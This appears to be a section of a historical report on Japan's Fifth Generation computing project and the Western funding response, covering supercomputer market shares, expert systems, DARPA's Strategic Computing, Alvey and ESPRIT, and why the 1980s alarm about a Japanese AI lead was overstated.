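Japanese companies doubled their share of the world's installed supercomputers between 1986 and 1992, but Cray kept more than half. These figures come from counts by researchers at the University of Mannheim, published in TOP500's *Overall Development* and TOP500's *Worldwide Statistics 1986-1992* (1994):

| | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers installed worldwide | 187 | 530 |
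| Made by Cray | 63% | 57% |
| Made by Control Data | 16% | None counted |
| Made by Fujitsu | 16% | 27% |
| Made by Hitachi | 4% | 8% |
| Made by NEC | 1% | 8% |
| Located in the United States and Canada | 53% | 33% |
| Located in Japan | 19% | 41% |

The American share fell by 22 percentage points, and Control Data, which left the market in 1989, accounted for 16 of them. Many of its customers apparently bought "mini-supercomputers" from smaller American companies such as Convex instead of turning to Fujitsu or NEC. The Mannheim researchers did not count these machines, so the table makes the swing towards Japan look larger than it was.

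A count of supercomputers also gives small machines the same weight as large ones. By 1992 most experts thought Japan had become dominant. In 1993 the first TOP500 list ranked machines by measured speed, and the researchers who published it were astonished to find the United States far ahead. Many of the machines in Japan were Fujitsu's entry-level models.

Most Japanese supercomputers also stayed in Japan. In the late 1980s Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu had sold 45 of its 61 machines there, and Hitachi all 16. A few years later, TOP500's *Supercomputing in Japan* found only three Japanese systems in the United States, two of them installed by Japanese manufacturers to adapt software. It attributed this mainly to an American market that was "virtually closed" to them. American companies faced obstacles in Japan too, and in both countries the government was the main buyer. Sales are therefore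 weak evidence of which machines were better.

The Lax panel's 1982 warning proved partly right. Serious competition came, and Japan took the lead in single-processor speed. American dominance weakened but did not end, as Cray was still the largest supercomputer maker ten years later.

In 1981, a developer at Fujitsu told a European visitor that Cray's machines would be superior for two more generations and then only equal or inferior. The visitor later co-wrote TOP500's *Developments in Japan* (1996), which judged the forecast close to coming true. This is one person's memory of a conversation, and people tend to remember the forecasts that worked. Still, by 1994 Japanese companies had made 12 of the world's 20 fastest computers, according to the National Research Council.

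### The JTEC panel on advanced computing

In November 1989 a JTEC panel spent a week visiting Japanese laboratories and computing centres. It judged Japan equal to the United States or ahead of it in electronic components, data storage, supercomputers and the hardware for combining sound and pictures. The United States was clearly ahead in computer architecture, software and the ways people interact with computers. Japan was gaining in the first two areas but not the third.

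The panel's careful ratings fit the supercomputer tests well. They also show how little Japan's strength in electronics had helped with the original aims of the Fifth Generation project. ICOT had set out to change the architecture of computers and make them easier to talk to, and the panel found Japan behind in both areas.

Gamota compiled a more detailed chart from JTEC's studies in about 1991. These are some of his ratings of Japan:

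| Field | Strong | Competitive | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Memory | Logic | Microprocessors |
| Computers | Parts for laptops | Supercomputer hardware | Workstations and personal computers |
| Storage | Optical | Magnetic | |
| Software | Software factories | Software engineering | Research and products |
| Telecommunications | Components and fibre optics | Mobile | Networks |

The panel also predicted that Japan would come to dominate advanced computing hardware unless the United States took new initiatives. Gamota found a similar belief throughout JTEC's reports that Japan would dominate more and more high-technology markets if trends continued.

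Nobody can strictly test the panel's forecast, because the United States did take new initiatives. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, for example, DARPA moved more of its supercomputer funding to parallel machines built from commercial processors. But the forecast assumed that Japan would otherwise keep gaining, and Japan's gains soon stopped. The United States regained the overall lead in chips in 1993, and Japan's share of the 20 fastest computers fell from 12 in 1994 to 2 in 2003.

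The panel's ratings showed the weakness in its forecast: they treated architecture and hardware as separate contests, with the United States ahead in architecture. But a new architecture could make the other side's hardware less valuable, and parallel machines built from cheap processors did this to Japan's fast, expensive machines. After only a week's trip, the panel was understandably much better at judging the laboratories it had visited than at predicting the market.

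### Feigenbaum's panel on expert systems

Japan came closest to matching the United States in AI with ordinary expert systems, which ran on commercial computers. Feigenbaum's JTEC panel reported on them in May 1993, ten years after his warning in *The Fifth Generation*. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* summarised its findings, which were much more modest than the "unequivocal advantage" he had predicted:

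- The United States led in both the quality and the quantity of basic research.
- In applied research the two countries did about the same amount, but Japan's was better.
- Japanese and American applications were about equal in quality. They were also about equal in number relative to the size of each economy, and Japan's number was growing faster.
- Japan led in combining expert systems with other software, in using them in consumer products and in supporting the people who built them.

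Feigenbaum's favourite example was Sekisui Heim, a maker of prefabricated houses. It learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority interest in a small AI company and spent about $3.5 million applying the technology to manufacturing. It estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum also pointed out that large computer makers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu supplied and supported expert systems in Japan, while American customers mostly had to rely on small software companies. The Japanese companies that had been reluctant about ICOT were thus willing to sell a form of AI that customers already wanted.

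The panel's findings deserve some caution. Feigenbaum had long promoted expert systems, in research and in business, so he had reasons to admire a country that used them enthusiastically. He and his colleagues also let their Japanese hosts review the draft, and that review could not be relied on to catch excessive praise. "Equal relative to the size of the economy" also means that Japan had fewer systems in total.

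The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reached similar conclusions. It estimated the world market for AI in 1993 at about $900 million, of which the United States had over 60 per cent. All 34 companies and 22 universities surveyed said that the United States still led or that its lead was eroding. Half of the companies and 59 per cent of the universities said that the lead was eroding and the country was already behind in some areas. Many respondents depended on federal research money, and defence budgets were falling, so they had an interest in sounding worried.

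They agreed that Japan led in nearly all aspects of fuzzy logic, which an American university researcher had invented about 30 years earlier. In fuzzy logic, a rule can apply partly instead of only fully or not at all. For example, a washing machine might have one washing time for lightly soiled clothes and another for heavily soiled ones. If it rates a load as 70 per cent "heavily soiled" and 30 per cent "lightly soiled", it can blend the two times in those proportions. Japanese companies used fuzzy logic in washing machines, camcorders, lifts and car transmissions.

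Japan had a real lead in fuzzy logic, a branch of AI that suited companies that were good at making appliances. This lead had little to do with the machine that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described, because controlling a washing machine doesn't require understanding. Fuzzy logic also made little money for AI companies, with American sellers taking in only about $6 million from it in 1993.

AI as a whole was still a poor business. Four publicly traded American AI companies that the Commerce Department examined lost $106 million on sales of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. The world AI market in 1993 was smaller than Japan's 1983 exports to the United States of computers, peripherals and components, which Davidson put at over $1.5 billion. Even a large Japanese lead in the AI of the time would not have made Japan the dominant industrial power.

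### Microprocessors, personal computers and software

The most important development in computing was the microprocessor, which puts a computer's whole processor on one chip, and it came from outside both of MITI's projects. The American company Intel shipped the first in 1971, and by the early 1980s microprocessors were good enough for simple computers that did serious work. According to the National Research Council, these cheap, mass-produced chips then transformed every part of the computer industry, supercomputers last.

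Microprocessors had the advantage of being made in much larger numbers. Companies usually made fewer than 100 of each supercomputer model. If a processor costs $100 million to design and goes into 50 machines, each machine has to recover $2 million of the cost. If it goes into ten million personal computers, each has to recover only $10. Microprocessors therefore improved quickly and stayed cheap, and by the end of the 1980s a single one could be faster than a supercomputer's processor on work that did not involve long lists. For the rest, engineers began to connect hundreds or thousands of microprocessors and divide the work among them. By 1992 the American company Thinking Machines had 86 parallel computers installed, although its early models still used processors of its own design.

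Japanese companies led the world in mass-producing memory, but their success did not carry over to microprocessors. One company's memory chip could replace another's once they had agreed on specifications. A microprocessor, however, runs only software written for its design, so customers who already own programs have a strong reason to stay with the same kind of chip, and a better or cheaper processor is not enough to win them over. This probably explains much of why Gamota rated Japan strong in memory and weak in microprocessors.

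Japanese computer makers had also spent about two decades mostly building mainframes, the large central computers used by companies and governments, to match IBM's. By the mid-1980s they had succeeded, but customers were starting to leave mainframes. According to the Commerce Department, companies moved to many smaller computers spread across the organisation and connected by networks. Gamota rated Japan weak in personal computers, workstations, networks and software products, which were replacing mainframes.

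Supercomputer figures show the reversal most clearly. In 1993 the three Japanese makers supplied 22 per cent of the total computing power on the TOP500 list, while Cray supplied about a third and four other American companies about 40 per cent. The American share of machines on the list rose from under 80 per cent that year to over 90 per cent by 2004. IDC, a market research firm quoted by the National Research Council, put the American share of all high-performance technical computing at 98 per cent in 2003. The share was 88 per cent for the most demanding problems, where Japanese machines were strongest.

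Trade barriers account for some of this. An American anti-dumping case in the mid-1990s forced Japanese supercomputers out of the United States until 2003. But American companies also gained market share in Europe and most other markets, which the case did not cover, so better value must have played a large part. Some Japanese makers took the same approach. Fujitsu's AP3000 of 1996 was a parallel supercomputer built from UltraSPARC processors, designed by the American company Sun.

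### Strengths that lasted

Japan's success in fast scientific computing continued after both MITI projects ended. In February 1993 the National Aerospace Laboratory began running the Numerical Wind Tunnel, a parallel machine with a peak of 280 billion operations a second. It led the TOP500 list in 1994 and 1995. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Numerical Wind Tunnel*, researchers used the machine to simulate turbulence and to help develop an experimental spaceplane and a small supersonic jet. Fujitsu turned the design into a commercial product, the VPP500, which used the gallium arsenide chips mentioned earlier.

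Ordinary Japanese researchers also benefited. TOP500's *Japanese Supercomputer Evolution* (1995) reports that about 300 supercomputers had been installed in Japanese universities, companies and research centres in ten years, starting from a couple of imported Crays. By the mid-1990s Japan had more supercomputing power per inhabitant than the United States and over four times as much as Europe. In 2002 NEC's Earth Simulator became the world's fastest computer by a wide margin, and it remained the fastest until 2004.

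Japanese companies were also strong in less glamorous parts of computers. Gamota rated them highly in flat displays, optical storage, laptop components and the light sensors used in cameras. In displays, George Heilmeier of the American company RCA had shown that an electric field could form images in a liquid crystal. RCA did not see its value, but Japanese companies kept working on it and built a large industry on it. The three companies that received the most American patents were General Electric, Westinghouse and IBM in 1979, and Hitachi, Toshiba and Canon in 1989.

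## What did the West do in response, and did it change the outcome?

In the 1980s Western governments and companies put roughly $3.3 billion into new computing programmes, about ten times what the Japanese government spent on ICOT. Much of this money had little to do with AI. Fear of Japan made the money easier to obtain, though it did not inspire every plan. The programmes probably had little to do with Japan's failure to take the lead in AI.

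### MCC and the 1984 antitrust law

Michael Dertouzos, the MIT laboratory director who compared the Japanese threat to Pearl Harbor, was among the first Americans to act on it. When he learned of the Fifth Generation plan, he "got on the horn and started screaming", as he put it, and wrote to the presidents of computer companies. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the Defense Department's AI programme, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, was partly responding to Dertouzos when he called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida, early in 1982. They agreed to pool some of their research.

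The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Each company paid a fee to join, at first $150,000 and later $1 million, and then paid for the research programmes it chose. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a programme could use its patents, whereas ICOT offered its results to everyone. MCC's programmes covered chip packaging, software, computer-aided design and computer architecture, and AI was only one part of the architecture programme. The members had copied the joint laboratory that Americans admired in Japan, but without a ministry behind it, and many of them did not want government money because of the red tape.

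American antitrust law made such cooperation risky. A court could make companies that had conspired to restrict competition pay three times the damage they had caused. IBM and AT&T declined to join MCC in 1982, perhaps because both had recently faced the Justice Department in antitrust cases. Congress reduced the risk in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited liability for joint research to the actual damage. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered, according to Roland and Shiman. The law cost the government almost nothing. It applied to every industry, so AI can account for only a small part of its effect.

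### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The largest American response came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Robert Kahn had taken over its computing office in 1979 on condition that the office's budget would grow. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances, and that cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, asked his staff for ideas in 1981, and Kahn proposed a large programme that autumn, just as Japan announced its own.

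DARPA published the final plan, *Strategic Computing*, on 28 October 1983, promising a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence. Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid in which better chips would make faster computers possible, those computers would run AI programs, and the programs would support military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the applications as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

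The robotic vehicle shows how ambitious this was. It was supposed to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, finding its own way and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the new one had to be at least 70 times as fast. A draft from May 1983 also contained two targets that closely matched Japan's: 100 million logical inferences per second by 1990, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

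Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to run such a programme. Cooper, who had managed a NASA space centre, wanted fixed goals and dates that he could show Congress. Kahn compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, whose members could not have said in advance what they would find. McCarthy had made a similar objection to copying the Apollo programme. Cooper mostly won, and the published plan included detailed timelines to 1993.

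Congress approved the programme in December 1983. It spent about $1 billion over ten years, in addition to DARPA's existing computing budget.

### What defence officials said about Japan

In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. He noted that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the three main areas of research were still chips, computer architecture and AI. Cooper had asked for a stronger military case, and a Soviet threat suited a defence budget better than a Japanese one.

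Cooper, Kahn and other officials came back from visits to Japan privately convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong technical path, but they used the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for it.

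Members and staff of Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He recommended that DARPA spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Feigenbaum told the House science committee that reasoning machines were "inevitable" and suggested DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. According to Roland and Shiman, computer scientists mocked him as Chicken Little while Congress took him seriously. Their account supports Feigenbaum's belief that his book helped Strategic Computing by winning over congressional staff.

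Cooper's confession may reflect hindsight. Roland and Shiman began their research in 1992, when ICOT's disappointing results were already known, and Garvey has warned that many Americans claimed only afterwards to have doubted the threat. But the drafts from 1982 and 1983 support Cooper, because officials who thought Japan was the main reason for the programme are unlikely to have replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, which gave them unusual access to its staff, but later withdrew its funding, so they had little reason to flatter those staff.

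At least some of the Pentagon's concern about Japan was sincere. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary in charge of research, was particularly worried about the Fifth Generation project. Kahn thought the United States was clearly ahead but did not want to ignore a country that had done so well in cars and chips.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain's response began in October 1981, when the Department of Industry sent a mission of civil servants, academics and business people to the Tokyo conference to find out whether Britain could work with the Japanese. The mission decided that Britain would do better to copy their approach at home. In July 1982 the industry minister, John Butcher, conceded in Parliament that British support for this kind of research was "rather fragmentary" (Hansard, 1982). He had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey, senior technical director of British Telecom.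 It reported in October 1982. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) described the committee as a response to the Japanese programme.

Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, told the House of Commons on 28 April 1983 that the new Alvey programme would give British industry "secure access to the new technology". In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, Ostler (1990) detected a fear that foreigners might deny Britain the technology, but pointed out that nobody had suggested British customers would be unable to buy it. Americans had worried in the same way about Japanese chips.

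The Alvey Programme ran until 1990 and cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) puts the cost at about £940 million in 2018 money and says the programme is still the largest British one of its kind. It covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with machines. John Alvey wanted the committee to begin with a business case. He gave up after arguing for one for about an hour at the first meeting, so the committee organised the programme around technologies rather than customers.

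The largest Alvey project, Flagship, involved the companies ICL and Plessey, Imperial College London and Manchester University. Papers Past's *British plan for fifth generation computer*, a New Zealand newspaper report from February 1986, describes Flagship's goal as a computer that could talk in several languages and simulate thought. The newspaper may have exaggerated, but if it didn't, British researchers were pursuing a goal that ICOT had largely dropped before it opened.

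The European Community started ESPRIT in 1984. Its first phase ran until 1988 with a budget of 1.5 billion ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro, and the Community and the participating companies each paid half. Treleaven, who had attended the Tokyo conference and later advised the European Commission, wrote that the Commission set up ESPRIT in response to the Japanese plan. Government delegations at the conference had concluded that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computer products.

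That explanation of ESPRIT is probably too simple. Treleaven also described European companies and universities that had little contact with each other, and researchers who looked to the United States for technical leadership. Europe would have had these problems even without Japan's plan, but the plan gave governments a reason to deal with them and an example to follow.

### Which plans came first?

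American worries about Japanese electronics had led to action before the Tokyo conference. In 1979 the Pentagon launched a programme to improve military chips, at a planned cost of $320.5 million over six years. That year DARPA also began to fund MOSIS, a service that let university researchers send chip designs over a computer network and receive finished chips within weeks. Both were responses to progress in chips, since the Japanese AI project did not yet exist.

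Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out too late to prompt any of the programmes. By the end of 1982, Norris had held his meeting in Orlando, Kahn had written his first proposal and Alvey's committee had reported. The book does seem to have helped Strategic Computing get through Congress.

The Tokyo conference had more influence, particularly in Britain, where it led directly to Alvey. British ministers had no comparable programme in preparation and appointed the Alvey committee because of Japan. The conference was also a cause of MCC, along with older worries about chips. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* describes both Alvey and MCC as products of the perceived "threat" and contrasts them with research institutes in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe that took up ICOT's scientific ideas.

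Japanese competition was mostly a selling point for Strategic Computing. Kahn had wanted to expand computing research since 1979, and Roland and Shiman write that he conceived the programme as "a source of patronage for his professional family". The Reagan administration was greatly increasing defence spending, so he would probably have received more money even without a Japanese rival, though he might have received a smaller increase or waited longer for it.

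Ostler saw a similar mixture in Britain. He thought Alvey came from more than panic over the Tokyo conference, but he wrote that its promoters had used "panic talk" about Japan to get companies interested. Even if they exaggerated the threat, they may have had good reasons for the programme.

### How much did the West spend?

Converting each budget at a rough average exchange rate for the period gives these totals:

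| Programme | Period | Budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1 billion | $1,000 million |
| MCC | 1983–91 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Alvey | 1983–90 | £350 million | $525 million |
| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU | $1,500 million |
| **Western total** | | | **$3,325 million** |
| ICOT | 1982–92 | 54.15 billion yen | $340 million |

The Western total is 9.8 times ICOT's spending. The ratio falls to about eight with Ishikawa's figure of $417 million for ICOT, or to about five without ESPRIT. The total may be too low, because Roland and Shiman give $300 million for MCC's first eight years but also say that its annual budget was approaching $70 million in 1985. Ostler called ESPRIT "an order of magnitude greater" than Alvey, which makes sense only if he included ESPRIT's later phases.

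The figure for ICOT covers only what the Japanese government paid, so a fairer comparison leaves out company money. Western governments spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, $300 million on Alvey and $750 million on the first phase of ESPRIT. Together, these come to about six times ICOT's budget.

Much of this money did not go to AI. Strategic Computing paid for gallium arsenide chips, only one of Alvey's four areas was mainly about AI, and ESPRIT also supported office systems and factory automation. If only a quarter of the public money went to AI, that was about $510 million, one and a half times ICOT's whole budget. ICOT also spent part of its budget on hardware, so even on this assumption the West probably spent more on AI.

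The United States was already outspending ICOT before the response began, but through many separate grants, not the single large project that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said it needed to start. Kahn's office had a budget of $82 million in 1982, while ICOT averaged about $34 million a year over the decade. His office supported many kinds of computing, but it was only one part of American research.

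### What the programmes achieved

Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. Its robotic vehicle learned to follow roads and laid a foundation for later research on driverless vehicles. The programme also paid for DART, an AI program that helped American forces plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Its work on parallel computers was probably more important, and it funded new companies such as Thinking Machines. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

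Some experts had expected this. A Defense Science Board study of December 1984 supported the programme, but two members dissented in part. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's most important mainframe, doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the New York University computer scientist who had expected AI to take centuries, became head of DARPA's computing office and cut its AI funding severely.

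Alvey brought universities and companies together but left no major new product. Oakley's memoir has a chapter on errors, including the bulk purchase of an untried British computer for the programme's researchers. Ostler complained that nobody had worked out what this mistake had cost. He also criticised the government for ending the programme just as it had created a research community. By his figures, public money fell from about £40 million a year to less than £20 million. Ostler had worked on the successor programme, so he knew the effects well but also had a reason to resent the cuts.

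Treleaven thought ESPRIT had turned Europe's researchers into a single community. His university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. This was a real change, but it is hard to compare with the commercial defeat that governments had feared. MCC developed some technology for its members and closed in 2000.

### Did the response prevent a Japanese lead?

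A defender of Feigenbaum and McCorduck could argue that they were right and that the West prevented the outcome they warned of by heeding them. Because the West's response may have changed the outcome, the scorecard for ICOT left several of their claims untested.

Some evidence supports this defence. The response was large, and every major programme was under way within about three years of the Tokyo conference. Some of the people behind it really were afraid of Japan. Miller wrote in 1985 that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress. In memory chips, where the American response came late, Japan did take the market.

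But this defence holds only if the new programmes produced the American lead of the 1990s, and most of that lead came from elsewhere. Much of it was in personal computers and the microprocessors inside them. The Apple II appeared in 1977 and IBM's personal computer in 1981. Companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than Strategic Computing's billion dollars. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that Kahn did not see how important personal computers would become. Brooks came closer in 1984, when he recommended powerful microcomputers and observed that the market was already driving their development.

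The American lead in networks also had older origins. Kahn had designed the basic rules of the internet with Vinton Cerf in the 1970s, and the American military adopted them as a standard in 1980. Government money mattered a great deal, but DARPA had spent it before anyone worried about the Fifth Generation project. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* adds that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. MCC is an even less likely source of the lead, since IBM had declined to join and AI was a small part of MCC's work.

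The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a study for Congress, called the American research system "remarkably adaptable". It advised focusing more on removing barriers to useful change than on stimulating it. This view fits the later history of personal computers better than the idea that only an emergency programme could save the industry.

The defence also requires that Japan would have won if the West had done nothing. If so, ICOT should have been pulling ahead before the Western programmes had time to work. The Canadian team that visited in late 1984 found no sign that it was. Strategic Computing had awarded its first 39 research contracts only that year, so it could not have been the reason ICOT was not pulling ahead.

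ICOT's main problems were internal. It neglected common-sense reasoning, and companies such as Hitachi were already reluctant to take part more than a year before Congress approved Strategic Computing. The American companies whose workstations overtook ICOT's processors would have improved their machines anyway, because they had a large market to win. No Western government tried to obstruct ICOT. Hansard (1985) records that a delegation from ICOT's management committee came to Britain that October to return a visit by the Alvey team.

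The American programme itself is the strongest evidence against the defence. Strategic Computing shared some of ICOT's targets, spent about three times as much and could draw on the world's leading AI researchers, but it did not achieve machine intelligence either. ICOT was therefore very unlikely to have succeeded even without American competition.

Without the fear of Japan, DARPA might have spent less on parallel computers in the 1980s, and American companies might have taken longer to overtake Japan in supercomputers. In that case, Japan would have kept its advantage in scientific computing for a few more years, but it would have been no closer to building a machine that could understand what people said to it.

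## Why did the alarm overshoot, and was it threat inflation?

The alarm overshot mainly because people overestimated what AI could do within ten years, which made any well-funded project look decisive. Some of the most alarming claims were threat inflation, because they went well beyond the evidence available at the time. Others were honest mistakes, and some of the spending made sense as a precaution.

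### Goals read as forecasts

The Japanese planners described the computers they wanted, and many Western readers took this as a forecast of what Japan would have. JIPDEC said in the preface to its English report that the committee had looked for the "most desirable" computer systems for the 1990s. Treleaven thought the planning was the most valuable part of the project. The planners had gathered the best information they could find around the world, built a consensus among Japan's experts and passed the result to Japanese companies. Such a plan can help companies and laboratories work in the same direction even if they miss most of its targets.

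Feigenbaum and McCorduck moved from describing Japan's plan to predicting its success within a few lines. In the condensed version of their book in *Creative Computing*, they wrote that the Japanese "are planning the miracle product", meaning knowledge, and then that "they're going to give the world the next generation" of computers. People also remembered the planned budget better than the actual one. In his 2007 interview for the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum still put the cost at about $1 billion. That is close to the original plan, including company money, but more than twice what Ishikawa says MITI spent.

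A published goal is still some evidence of what will happen, especially when it comes from a ministry with MITI's reputation. Misreading goals also cannot explain the boldest predictions, which went further than the Japanese themselves did. Ahl (1984), in *Progress on the project*, interviewed Fuchi, ICOT's director, that April. Feigenbaum had suggested that expert systems could improve fishing fleets' catches and energy management. Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect such results from the ten-year project. Ahl also asked about spin-offs, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected to be enormous even if the project failed. There had been none so far, and Fuchi said "we don't think of such things". In his view, companies that wanted short-term benefits could look after themselves.

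### From catching up to discovery

Many observers assumed that the methods Japan had used to win the memory chip market would also work for AI. Tsongas and Tyson, the Canadian visitors and Kahn's first proposal at DARPA all relied on this assumption to some extent.

A forecaster could have tested the assumption in 1983 by looking at MITI's record in software and AI instead of manufacturing. Two joint software projects had failed, and the earlier AI project had not produced a machine that understood speech. Three projects are a small sample, but they resembled ICOT's work much more closely than making steel or memory chips did.

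Gamota later described two features of Japanese research that help explain the difference. Japanese laboratories mostly solved incremental problems closely tied to products, while American ones attempted "giant leaps". Government supplied less than 20 per cent of research and development funding in Japan, compared with about half in the United States. Japan's industrial success therefore came largely from companies funding small, steady improvements themselves, whereas the Fifth Generation project depended on MITI's money and needed a breakthrough.

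The mistake was easy to make because anyone who had dismissed Japanese cars and chips had been wrong, so another claim that Japan had reached its limit sounded complacent. But Japan's industrial record only explains why people expected Japan to win the race for AI, not why they thought the winner would gain so much.

### Too much faith in AI

For Japan to gain a decisive lead, AI had to become very powerful within about a decade and Japan had to get there first. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had a 10 per cent chance of becoming that powerful, and that Japan had a 30 per cent chance of leading if it did. The chance of a decisive Japanese lead was then 3 per cent. Someone who took the success of AI for granted would have put it at 30 per cent, so the alarm could have been ten times too high even if people judged Japan correctly.

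Most of the public debate was about Japan's engineers, money and determination, which affect *q*, but the forecasts failed because of *p*. The American and British programmes pursued similar goals with more money and also missed them.

Feigenbaum's own experience gave him reason to think AI would advance quickly. His group at Stanford had built MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections, then removed the medical knowledge to leave a general tool called EMYCIN. To test it, he and his colleague Penny Nii interviewed a lung specialist from a San Francisco hospital for an afternoon and evening, then visited him weekly for a few weeks. Within a month they had a program that wrote a diagnosis from the readings of a spirometer, an instrument that measures breathing. When word got out, Stanford sent hundreds of copies of EMYCIN to people who wanted to build their own systems.

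The lung program was an unusually easy case, with a single specialist, a single instrument and a narrow question. Anyone who had built it in a month might well expect to do the same for most professions. But a general practitioner or a lawyer has to decide which facts matter before applying any rule, and nobody had found a way to program that ability.

Fuchi, the project's director, was less confident. He told Ahl that he had held "a very skeptical opinion of AI for a long time", although he did not think it was impossible. He thought the field needed many approaches, including research on human thought, and that existing computer technology was not enough. He apparently expected less from AI than some of the Westerners who feared his project.

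Americans had also overestimated AI long before Japan entered the field. As Garvey recounts, Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Fear of Japan cannot have caused that error, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the similar error in 1983 either.

### Little use of Japanese sources

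Some errors came from not reading what Japan had published. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) came out in English in the autumn of the Tokyo conference. Any journalist who read it could have learned that the planners had left exotic new circuits out of the project, but *Physics Today* still got this wrong three years later.

By about 1991, according to Gamota, MITI alone offered 17 publications in English, and anyone could buy many of the government's English reports at a bookshop across the street from the ministry. Few Americans did. In 1987 Japan bought nearly three times as much technical information from the United States as it sold there.

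But better information did not always calm people. Gamota describes two senior American technologists who were reluctant to join JTEC panels because they thought they already knew what Japan was doing. Visiting Japan changed their minds completely, and one of them then went back at least twice a year. Gamota does not say which way their opinions moved, but the one who kept returning had probably found more worth seeing than he expected.

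Ignorance also doesn't explain well the errors of the people who did most to raise the alarm, since Feigenbaum and DARPA's officials had all been to Japan and seen its research for themselves. Neglect of Japanese sources better explains the errors of journalists and legislators, whom they advised.

### Who gained from the alarm?

Researchers, government agencies and computer makers all stood to gain if Congress believed that Japan was about to win. Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over ten years, or a little over 40 cents a year for each American. Few taxpayers would campaign against a programme to save that much, but a laboratory that hoped for several million dollars had a strong reason to support it. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme a success already because "We've got the money." The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*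 describes threat inflation in American politics as an attempt "to confuse and excite an audience to win its support for some policy".

The press had its own reasons for spreading the alarm. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that journalists had tired of the unsolved energy crisis and that Western countries were "ready for another bout of viewing with alarm".

Financial self-interest doesn't fully explain the alarm. McCarthy published his doubts even though his own field, AI, would have benefited from more federal money, and Schwartz and Brooks also spoke against the optimism about AI. Many ordinary Americans who had nothing to gain were afraid of Japan.

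Self-interest explains more convincingly why so few people corrected the exaggeration. Cooper and his colleagues at DARPA knew enough to tell Congress that Japanese AI was weak, but they kept this to themselves while Congress was deciding on their budget.

### Garvey's thesis: threats in place of promises

Garvey argues that Feigenbaum raised money by warning of a Japanese threat because AI researchers could no longer raise it with promises.

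Garvey begins with the predictions of 1958. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that they were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away. The Defense Department's new research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), then began to fund AI generously. The AI scientist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers got "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration", because they felt each new proposal had to promise at least as much as the one before. When the results fell short in the early 1970s, the agency cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

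According to Garvey, Feigenbaum's technical plan for reviving AI research was expert systems, and his social plan was to present AI as something Japan would have if Americans did not pay for it. Funders who no longer believed that American researchers would build intelligent machines might still worry that the Japanese would.

Garvey treats promises and threats as roughly equivalent, because both are statements about the future that commit the speaker to a course of action. But Feigenbaum was warning Americans about what other people would do, not threatening anyone, and a warning doesn't commit the speaker to anything. This strengthens Garvey's argument, since ARPA could punish researchers for failing to deliver a thinking machine, but nobody could cut Feigenbaum's grant for Japan's failure to deliver one.

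The timing and Feigenbaum's wish to reach people who might fund AI also fit Garvey's account. Garvey is also right that few people judged the Western programmes as severely as they judged ICOT.

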